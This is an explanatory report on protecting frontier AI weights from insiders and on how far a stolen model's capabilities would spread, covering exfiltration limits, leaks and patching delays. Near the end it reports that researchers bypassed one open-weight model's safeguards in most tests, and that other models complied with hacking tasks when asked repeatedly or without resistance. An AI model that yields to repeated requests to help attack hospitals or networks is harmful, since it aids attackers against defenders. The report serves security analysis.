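Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent between computers. But a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model, and an administrator who controls the computer might read them then. Confidential computing prevents this by making the weights readable only inside a sealed area of the chip, which also holds the key. The administrator can still start and stop the machine but can't see what it is processing.

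Experts agreed more about this measure than about almost any other. Those in RAND's 2024 study saw it as a major improvement, though the versions for AI chips were not yet ready for everyday use and did not protect against someone tampering with the hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth in importance among the areas that need work, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of that paper's contributors work for a company that sells AI security services, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations.

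Encryption in use limits what the people who run the machines can do, but it doesn't restrain those the laboratory has authorised to query the model. Somebody who can change the code inside the sealed area may also be able to extract what is held there. Nor does encryption protect anything an engineer already knows.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gets past all these controls still has to get the weights out of the building, and for a leading model they make a very large file. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, fills 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Sending that file over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 14 minutes. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, sending it takes about 97 days, and the theft has to go unnoticed for all that time.

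RAND gives, as an example, a much lower limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for machines on which researchers run their own code. At that speed, the same file would take about 300 years to transfer. The limit is far less effective against anything smaller.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model, one byte per parameter | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 97 days | 300 years |
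| The same model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 525 GB | 7 minutes | 49 days | 150 years |
| A small model of 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way | 4 GB | 3 seconds | 9 hours | 14 months |
| A two-page description of a training method | 5 KB | At once | At once | 45 seconds |

Models are commonly compressed to four bits per weight and still work fairly well. Many large models also consist of separate parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises laboratories to set their limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size. On that assumption, the 97-day transfer at 1 megabit per second would take less than ten days. RAND thinks this approach may stop working if small models become dangerous themselves.

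The effectiveness of output limits also depends on how many people have an allowance. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each receive 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 87 years to take out the full 1.05 terabytes. Fifty researchers would need 21 months, or less than three months if a quarter of the compressed model were enough for them. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an outsider who had taken over many of their accounts could do the same. A second limit on the total for all accounts addresses this. RAND mentions a limit of 1% of the size of the weights per year, or about 10 gigabytes here.

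RAND describes a heated debate among the experts over whether such limits work and how they would affect legitimate use. At SL4 the hardware restricts everything that leaves a protected site, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model that is about 1.7 kilobytes a second, or fewer than 300 English words, shared among all the site's customers. A popular chatbot produces far more text than that, so this limit would restrict legitimate use. A laboratory could perhaps apply a strict limit while a model is still in testing and only staff can reach it, then relax the limit at release. This would help in the insider scenario, because a thief's head start is most valuable before release.

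Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from carrying data out on a storage device, so the laboratory also has to control what people bring into the server rooms. As the last row of the table shows, the limits also do nothing to stop someone from sharing an insight from memory.

### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which the company activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope. That month's version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy included in this exclusion employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, the group that premise 2 is about. Anthropic still had some defences against them. When it announced the standard, it listed two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data among its measures, but it did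 not claim that these would stop a capable employee.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so a gap in its protection against insiders would not necessarily stop it from training a more capable model.

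Google DeepMind ties its commitments to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with serious cyberattacks, and SL3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so the recommendation would not include protection against them for a model that was dangerous only for its hacking abilities, like the one in this report's opening example.

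OpenAI's recent public statement is more general. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. She was replying to reports that staff had warned about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and that some had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. One of the newspaper's sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. That would be a large commitment, but it also suggests that much work remained.

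Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are now recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. This fits RAND's benchmarks, in which SL3 requires at least one security team member with direct experience of state-level attacks and SL4 requires more such experience.

Independent estimates of the levels laboratories have reached are vague. RAND's 2026 report said that many companies developing their own AI probably either had the measures for ISL1 and ISL2 or should want them, and that defence contractors and similar firms already work under conditions like those of ISL3. Neither RAND report grades a named laboratory. For OpenAI, the five people's account suggests a level at the lower end of the scale, because ISL2 already includes sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. They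 may be describing the company before the August changes.

Premise 1 therefore holds more strongly for some assets than for others. A laboratory willing to accept the inconvenience can limit who is able to copy the weights to a few dozen people. Limiting the use of a model it shares with partners is much harder, and limiting access to the ideas behind the model is harder still.

### What restriction costs

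These restrictions slow research. RAND expects staff to notice them from ISL3 onwards and thinks ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works altogether. At ISL4, employees would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might spot irregularities. ISL5 can include living quarters on site. The restrictions also hinder safety research. According to the 2024 report, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights and so fails the SL3 benchmark. The security team would also have to grow to at least 5% of the workforce, or 200 people in a company of 4,000.

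Commercial pressure makes these measures hard to accept. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The best reply is that RAND describes the lower levels, ISL1 and ISL2, as ordinary good practice with little burden, and that better interfaces would spare many researchers from needing the weights at all. This reply does not apply to the upper levels. Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security there was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

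Restricting access to other teams' work weakens internal criticism, because an engineer can't spot a mistake in a training method he isn't allowed to read about. It also makes it harder to combine ideas from different projects, which is often how research advances. A laboratory can reduce this loss by letting a few experienced reviewers into several compartments. Each reviewer could then leak a great deal, so the laboratory has to choose them carefully and keep their number small. RAND's scheme allows this compromise everywhere except in the top compartments at ISL5.

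Security staff may also treat nationality as evidence, which is a poor way to choose suspects. Concern about foreign pressure has some basis, since the best-known defendants in AI cases are Chinese and Saudi nationals, and RAND describes governments that threaten people through their families. But RAND's own examples of damaging spies include two Americans, Ana Montes, who passed secrets to Cuba because she opposed US policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who said he did it for money. If the check in the earlier example relied on nationality, most of its 50 innocent suspects would come from the same few countries, and some would leave for a competitor. Employees who expect suspicion are also less likely to tell their employer that somebody has threatened their parents, which the security team badly needs to know. Screening everyone with access to the weights in the same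 way avoids much of this, as long as the screeners don't reintroduce the bias through their own judgement.

Finally, limiting access leaves fewer people who can raise an alarm. If only 20 employees know that an unreleased model has failed a safety test, the public depends on one of them to speak up, and all 20 have signed confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 the company also reviews what its staff publish and sets rules for their use of social media. An employer could use such rules against critics. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say something close to this happened to them. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

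RAND's scheme includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, so a laboratory following it should have that protection before it sets up formal compartments. The confidential reports to regulators that Delaney and colleagues recommend would also help, since a regulator who already knows about the model can ask about its tests. Neither safeguard requires giving more people access to the weights. A whistleblower only needs to know what happened and be free to tell someone with the power to act.

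## What a stolen copy allows and how fast it spreads

An insider who gets past these controls may leave with the weights, the code or just an idea. Premise 3 requires that what he took will work elsewhere, and premise 4 requires that nobody can get it back. How far each premise holds depends on what he took and on the computers, data and skills of whoever ends up with it.

### What the weights give a thief

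Sella Nevo directs the RAND centre that produced the 2024 report on weights. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), he cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. Using a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

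The thief needs a program to run the model and may also need design details that the weights don't fully reveal. Somebody in the group has to understand machine learning. Nevo considered all this minor next to the cost of producing the weights, and an engineer who steals from his own employer may already have the skills. Once the copy runs on the group's own machines, the laboratory can't see what anyone asks it.

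The weights are much less useful for building the next model. Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal the model's design but little else about how the laboratory made it. He adds that a model trained on the laboratory's internal documents might reveal its methods to anyone who asked, but a reader replied that laboratories probably keep such documents out of the training data. If the reader is right, a thief with only the weights can adapt the model but can't easily make a better one.

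How quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on what the thief wants from it. Banerjee doubts that a buyer would pay much for weights when free models are only a couple of months behind. That makes sense for a company that wants to sell AI services, since its customers would soon prefer something newer. Nevo worries more about misuse, because a model able to do something terrible can still do it after the laboratory has released a better one. For example, a stolen model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can still find it until the hospital fixes the software, perhaps with the newer model's help. For this purpose, the copy loses value only as fast as defences improve.

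### Code without the model

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that accidentally included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release, so this was not an insider's theft. The leak is still a useful example because it let anyone see what a large body of a laboratory's code contains.

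The files contained a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. They did not include Claude's weights. Before the harness could answer any questions, someone who downloaded it would have had to connect it either to Claude, as a customer, or to another company's model.

Competitors had more to gain from the code, which VentureBeat (2026) called a blueprint for a commercially viable AI agent. It put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year, so the commercial damage may have been serious. A security researcher told Nolan that the files might also help skilled attackers understand how Anthropic runs its models and look for ways around its safeguards. The leak matters less for the insider scenario, because Claude Code was already on sale and people who read the leaked code could not do anything dangerous with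 it that a customer couldn't already do.

The same files would be more useful to someone who already had the weights. Nolan explains that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness. A stolen model without a harness might therefore do badly at long tasks. An insider with access to both the weights and the code would have good reason to take both, and the code is far smaller than the weights.

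Training code differs from a harness because a thief who wants a model from it must pay for the training, though the code itself contains many of the laboratory's methods. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, but calls the figure speculative. Suppose a group has one server with eight accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training GPT-5 on that server would take about 650 years. With 10,000 such accelerators it would take a little over six months, if the owner also had the training data and the staff to keep the run going.

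### Who can use a stolen idea

An insight alone is of no use to the five people in this report's opening example, who would also need accelerators, data and staff. The people who gain from a stolen insight are therefore mostly at other laboratories or work for states, and they can gain a great deal. RAND warns that losing an insight could erode a technological lead and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

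Two of Epoch AI's estimates give a rough idea of how much methods can matter. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about an eleventh of the figure for GPT-5. Better methods may not explain the whole difference, because Moonshot came later and could learn from other companies' published work, and the GPT-5 estimate could be well off. The comparison isn't evidence of theft, but it does show why a laboratory short of chips might want a technique more than a finished model, since it could use the technique in everything it trained afterwards.

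### Holding a copy and running it

The 1.05-terabyte model in the last section's example fits on an ordinary external drive. Running it is harder because the accelerators need all of the weights in their own fast memory.

A server with eight accelerators, each with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, has 1,128 GB in total. The weights take up 1,050 GB, which leaves 78 GB, or 7%, for the model to keep track of the text it is working on. If each token of text takes up 100 kilobytes (an invented figure, since it varies a lot between designs), 78 GB is enough for 780,000 tokens. The server could then handle about seven tasks at once, each with a text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

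The group could ease the shortage by compressing the weights to half their size. That would leave 603 GB free on the same server, nearly eight times as much as the full model leaves, though it would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat. Newer chips also help. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of memory, so four of them would hold the full model with 102 GB to spare.

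What the group could then do depends on the server's speed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours for the attack's 32 steps, and it allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If the server in the example processes 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt that uses all 100 million takes about 28 hours. The table uses that assumed speed.

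| Who has the copy | Hardware | What they could run |
|---|---|---|
| One user | A gaming computer with 24 GB of graphics memory | Could store the model but not run it at a useful speed |
| A criminal group | One server with eight accelerators | One copy of the model, and one full-length attempt every 28 hours |
| A state | 10,000 accelerators | 1,250 copies, and more than 1,000 full-length attempts a day |

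The lone user may not have to wait very long for a similarly capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from a year or less before. But that finding concerns ordinary progress and doesn't mean the stolen file is any easier to run.

One copy might be enough for a criminal group. Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits, meaning programs that use a flaw to break in, for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. If a group's model can do this kind of work, the group needs little computing power to break into a few chosen organisations, but it would need much more to run a fraud in which the model talks to each of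 millions of people.

States would benefit most from running many copies of a stolen model. Banerjee imagines a laboratory with an unreleased model that could speed up AI research fivefold. If a state stole that model and had the data centres to run many copies, its researchers could catch up much faster. A criminal group with the same file and a single server would gain almost nothing from the model's ability to speed up research. So premise 3 is true of the weights for anyone with a suitable server, but the harm may vary greatly between thieves.

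### When somebody publishes the copy

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan a week later, on 3 March. According to VICE, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public, and Meta did not deny the leak.

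Meta sent takedown requests after users put copies of LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing code and models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reports that a day after the leak, one user had the smallest of the four models running in about 22 GB of graphics memory. That model had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 65 billion, so most people who downloaded all four could run only some of them at home.

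A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said the leaker was an employee of a customer with early access. The copy was a compressed version of an older model, so Mistral lost less than it would have with its newest one. As with LLaMA, the model would have leaked even if all of the company's own staff were honest.

The LLaMA files spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so even very large files spread quickly. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the 1.05-terabyte model would take about 23 hours to download. If every holder passed on one full copy a day, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten days, and a takedown request on the eleventh day would be far too late. The number would stop growing once everyone who wanted the file had it.

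Small files can spread faster still. Users had copied the Claude Code files more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic removed them, according to *Inside Claude Code*. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that versions of the code remained online afterwards. This evidence supports premise 4 for anything that reaches the public, and the LLaMA case suggests that a company has hours to act, or a few days at most.

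The number of downloads would overstate the number of new attackers. If 40,000 people downloaded the 1.05-terabyte model, most would have no server to run it on. In the first weeks, the danger would come from the few who had one and anyone they let use it. Over the following years, more of the 40,000 would be able to run the model as hardware got cheaper and people found better ways to compress the weights.

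### Why a thief might keep it secret

Many thieves would have good reasons not to spread the AI, although older versions of the scenario often assume they would. The most obvious reason is that publishing it would give the capability to their rivals and to the people they want to attack.

Banerjee expects states to keep a stolen model to themselves, because it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned that they had taken it from an American company. The company could probably prove that the model was its own. For example, it might train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try that phrase on the suspect copy. Publishing the model would also alert the company, which would tighten its security and perhaps close the route that the thief had hoped to use again.

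A thief would make little money by offering the stolen model openly to customers. The laboratory can serve the same model more cheaply, since it has more accelerators and spreads its costs over more users. Banerjee assumes that if the laboratory hadn't yet released the model, it would do so in response and win the customers back. He suggests that a private sale to another government might bring in $100 million or more, though he doubts the weights would be worth that much to a buyer. A buyer would also pay less if the thief might soon sell the weights to someone else, so the thief has to keep the copy scarce.

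The thief most likely to publish a stolen model is an ideologue who thinks no company should own it, because posting it online achieves his goal and he doesn't mind losing exclusive access. But as the section on motives explained, most of the documented thefts were for money or career advancement, and none were for ideology. A thief therefore seems more likely to hoard the model than publish it, although the known cases are few and involve documents rather than weights.

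The thieves may also find it difficult to keep the model from leaking. If five people hold the copy and each has a 10% chance of leaking it within a year, the formula for leaks from a laboratory gives a 41% chance that at least one of them does. They have no security team to prevent this, and they can't go to the police. The group may therefore keep a stolen model to itself at first, only for it to become public later when one of the five quarrels with the others or needs money.

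### How much time a leak removes

Capabilities also spread without theft, because some companies publish the weights of models nearly as good as the best closed ones. The time open-weight models take to catch up is a rough measure of how much sooner a leak makes a capability public. If an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared in four months anyway, an insider who publishes a stolen model today makes that capability public four months early.

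Researchers measure this delay by finding how much earlier a closed model first did as well as a given open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the delay had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI tested the hacking ability of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found that they performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier.

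Newer figures are available. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's cyber index to GLM-5.3. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days on an index of general ability for the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
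|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026, Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

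The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how the lag changes. It is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Published figures can therefore differ partly because the researchers measured on different days.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured six to ten months for most of 2025, so its later result suggested that the lag was narrowing. But Barry's figure for a newer model is near the top of AISI's range, though Barry and AISI used different tests. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap for Chinese models, which make up most of the leading open-weight models, could grow to as much as nine months. One reason is that tighter American rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. The other is that American laboratories have become better at preventing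 distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days don't fit that forecast well, but one release isn't enough to refute it.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with tests that the models' developers could not have seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag of four months might really be closer to eight. The paper also notes that the private tests may be biased in the other direction, because people who run them often use an outside company to host the open-weight model, and some of these companies may run it badly.

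All of the figures may also understate how much sooner an insider's theft could make a capability public, because they measure the lag from the closed model's release, and the insider may have copied the model well before that. A leak would then bring the capability to the public early by the lag plus whatever was left of the restricted period. With a restricted period of six months, like GPT-4's, and a lag of four months, a leak on the first day of the restricted period would make the capability public ten months early.

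Anthropic's staff had access from 24 February 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits on its own. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also do this. Someone who stole Mythos on its first day at Anthropic would have had this ability up to seven months before anyone could download a model that had it. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. They do not claim that the two models are equally good at building exploits, so the thief's real advantage may have lasted longer than seven months.

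The lag, which ends only when everybody can have the capability, is different from the head start, H. For a thief with Mythos, H would have begun to shrink in April, when Anthropic gave the model to chosen defenders.

### Where the lag misleads

The gap in some abilities is wider than the average. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent closed models. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) CAISI had reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released. If an insider steals a model that has just made a large jump in one dangerous ability, the average is a poor guide to how long others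 will take to match it. AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict when open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made. It also said that its results for hacking should not be applied to other abilities.

Some abilities may never reach an open-weight model. A company that finds that its new model gives real help with biological weapons might decide not to publish the weights, and its competitors might do the same. Commercial choices can have a similar effect. Alibaba, which has published many of its models, offers its larger Qwen 4 only through its own service, according to Tom's Hardware. If nobody publishes a model with a given ability, a leak releases something the public would otherwise not have had, and the usual lag between closed and open-weight models can't be used to estimate the damage.

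Stolen insights cause a different problem because their effect can continue from one model to the next. Suppose a laboratory is seven months behind the leader, and a stolen technique saves it three months on each of its next two models. If the leader keeps to its old pace, the laboratory ends up only one month behind, even though no one stole a model. If that laboratory then published its weights, the lag would shrink for everyone. Earlier leaks may therefore have helped shorten the lag, so a short lag is not always reassuring evidence that leaks change little.

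Finally, the lag measures only the difference in what models can do, not in what their owners let people do with them. Someone with a stolen copy can avoid the refusals and monitoring that a customer faces, as with an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance.

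A thief who wants to hack into hospitals therefore keeps an advantage over the laboratory's customers even after the model goes on sale. He loses that advantage only when someone publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking.

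## How much time defenders and the public would have

A hospital can start preparing only when somebody warns it, while a thief can attack as soon as his copy works. According to premise 5, the attack can come first. That depends on the three delays that the first section called H, P and A, which together give the length of the unprotected period, U:

U = H + P − A.

Premise 5 fails for an attack if somebody warns the defenders early enough that their defences are ready by the time the thieves first misuse their copy of the AI.

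In this example with invented numbers, a laboratory finds the theft on day 17 and warns defenders the same day. The defenders need 90 days to prepare, so they are ready on day 107. The thieves start on day 30, which leaves 77 unprotected days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Calculation | Unprotected days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 + 90 − 30 | 77 |
| The laboratory finds the theft on day 7 | 7 + 90 − 30 | 67 |
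| The laboratory finds it on day 17 but warns nobody until day 32 | 32 + 90 − 30 | 92 |
| Defenders began preparing 40 days before the theft | 0 + 50 − 30 | 20 |
| The thieves need 60 days to do harm | 17 + 90 − 60 | 47 |

Saving a day in any of the three delays shortens the unprotected period by a day, but more days can be saved in preparation. If the laboratory had noticed the theft at once, there would still have been 60 unprotected days, but there would have been none if defenders had started preparing 60 days before the theft.

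The first attack can warn defenders. If they recognise it on the day it happens, H cannot be longer than A, so the unprotected period, U, cannot be longer than P, which is 90 days in the example. This holds even if the laboratory never notices the theft. But if the thieves secretly read a ministry's email for a year, defenders get no such warning and U has no limit.

Defenders also finish on different days. If organisations in the example become safe at an even rate between day 17 and day 107, about 14% are safe when the attacks begin. The others wait another 38 or 39 days on average, so the average across all organisations is 33 unprotected days instead of 77. A typical organisation is therefore exposed for less time, but a thief willing to attack any organisation can choose from those that finish last.

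### Finding, patching and installing

To remove a software flaw, someone has to find it and confirm it is real, the developers have to write a patch, and every organisation using the software has to install it. AI has mostly sped up the finding. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

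Other organisations have measured how long patches take to reach the computers that need them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* reports that the credit rating company used data from February 2026, before Mythos was public. CyberScoop reported that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control* gives Microsoft's figures by type of device.

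| What people had to do | Time taken | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Write a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos found | 2 weeks on average | Anthropic |
| Patch flaws that attackers were known to use | Median of 87 days | Moody's |
| Patch other flaws | Median of 107 days | Moody's |
| Fully patch a flaw | Median of 43 days | Verizon |
| Patch Windows workstations | Median of about 2 weeks | Microsoft |
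| Patch Windows servers | Median of over a month | Microsoft |
| Patch Linux servers and macOS applications | Sometimes over 10 weeks | Microsoft |
| Patch network appliances | Sometimes over a year | Microsoft |

Anthropic's two-week average is probably too optimistic, because it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and after a few weeks those were bound to be the quick ones. The Moody's and Verizon medians come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend. But Verizon's own median had risen from 32 days a year earlier, and the share of dangerous flaws that organisations fixed completely had fallen from 38% to 26%.

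Two weeks to write a patch and 87 days to install it add up to 101 days, close to the invented figure of 90. But 87 days is a median, so half the cases take longer. Public bodies may be slower still. According to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), they resolved only 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 46.2% for consumer goods companies. Those figures cover only customers of the security company Detectify. Its chief executive attributed the public bodies' delays to old equipment, slow purchasing, divided ownership and systems that staff cannot easily switch off, which would all remain after a warning about a stolen AI.

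The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the publication of a serious flaw and its first use in an attack, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). This average covers only flaws that attackers did use, 43 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft counts about 2,000 exploited flaws among nearly 383,000 published since 1999, so defenders who choose well can leave most flaws for later. This approach depends on attackers having limited time to write exploits, a limit that a stolen model would ease.

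So far, the feared wave of attacks has not happened. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it followed, and its head of intelligence said that the sharp rise in flaws found by AI had not led to a matching rise in exploitation. This suggests that A is often longer than the technology requires, because somebody still has to choose a target and want to attack it. This evidence does not refute Premise 5, which is only that harm *can* come first.

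### Biological attacks, fraud and persuasion

Defences against a biological attack take longer to build, because people have to make and distribute physical things. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. The British regulator authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later, and most of the world's people waited longer for a dose. This was unusually fast, and companies had already worked on related viruses. P could easily exceed a year for an engineered germ that nobody had studied.

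Governments can prepare some protection without knowing which germ attackers will use. They can stockpile masks, watch for unusual illness and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders. Taking these steps before any theft shortens P for any later attack. A is also longer for these attackers than for hackers, because a biological attack requires materials, laboratory skill and time for experiments that may fail. But a successful release of a contagious germ would go on doing harm after the attackers had stopped, and a formula that counts days doesn't capture that well.

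To guard against fraud, a bank can require a phone call to a known number before a large transfer, and it may be able to introduce that rule within weeks. Teaching its customers to distrust a familiar voice takes far longer. AI also helps defenders. Anthropic reported that Mythos helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Progress is hard to measure because, as Bengio and colleagues found, systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted scams are remains limited.

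The formula is hardest to apply to persuasion, because there is no clear point at which preparation is complete. Defenders cannot install a patch against a convincing argument, and teaching the public to doubt everything it reads does not make it safe. Platforms can remove networks of fake accounts, and election officials can prepare to correct false claims about voting, but these measures only limit the damage.

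### Giving defenders the model first

The largest example of staged access so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to let defenders prepare early. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike among the partners. Anthropic at first bound partners to confidentiality, but in May it allowed them to share what they found, so organisations outside the programme could learn of flaws in software they used.

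In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including hospitals and energy companies, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic told reporters that the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source code by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

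Fixes came much more slowly than discoveries. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches by October, or about one for every 14 flaws found. Only 33 organisations had supplied data, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

The record for open-source software looks worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. On 2 November the ledger held 7,349 findings, or 5,276 after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had sent 4,866 of these to maintainers who had not yet fixed them, was still preparing to report 193, and listed 217 as fixed. Only 15 of the fixes had come since September,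 according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Later in November, Anthropic reported a higher count of 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 findings, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The increase may come partly from better counting, since Anthropic had said in May that it was probably missing fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

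Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and many of the vulnerability reports they receive through Glasswing waste their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45. By early November he had examined 34 and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and business customers using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The evidence from Glasswing therefore supports staged access for organisations that have paid staff and control their own code, but for everyone else Glasswing has so far mainly produced a longer list of known problems.

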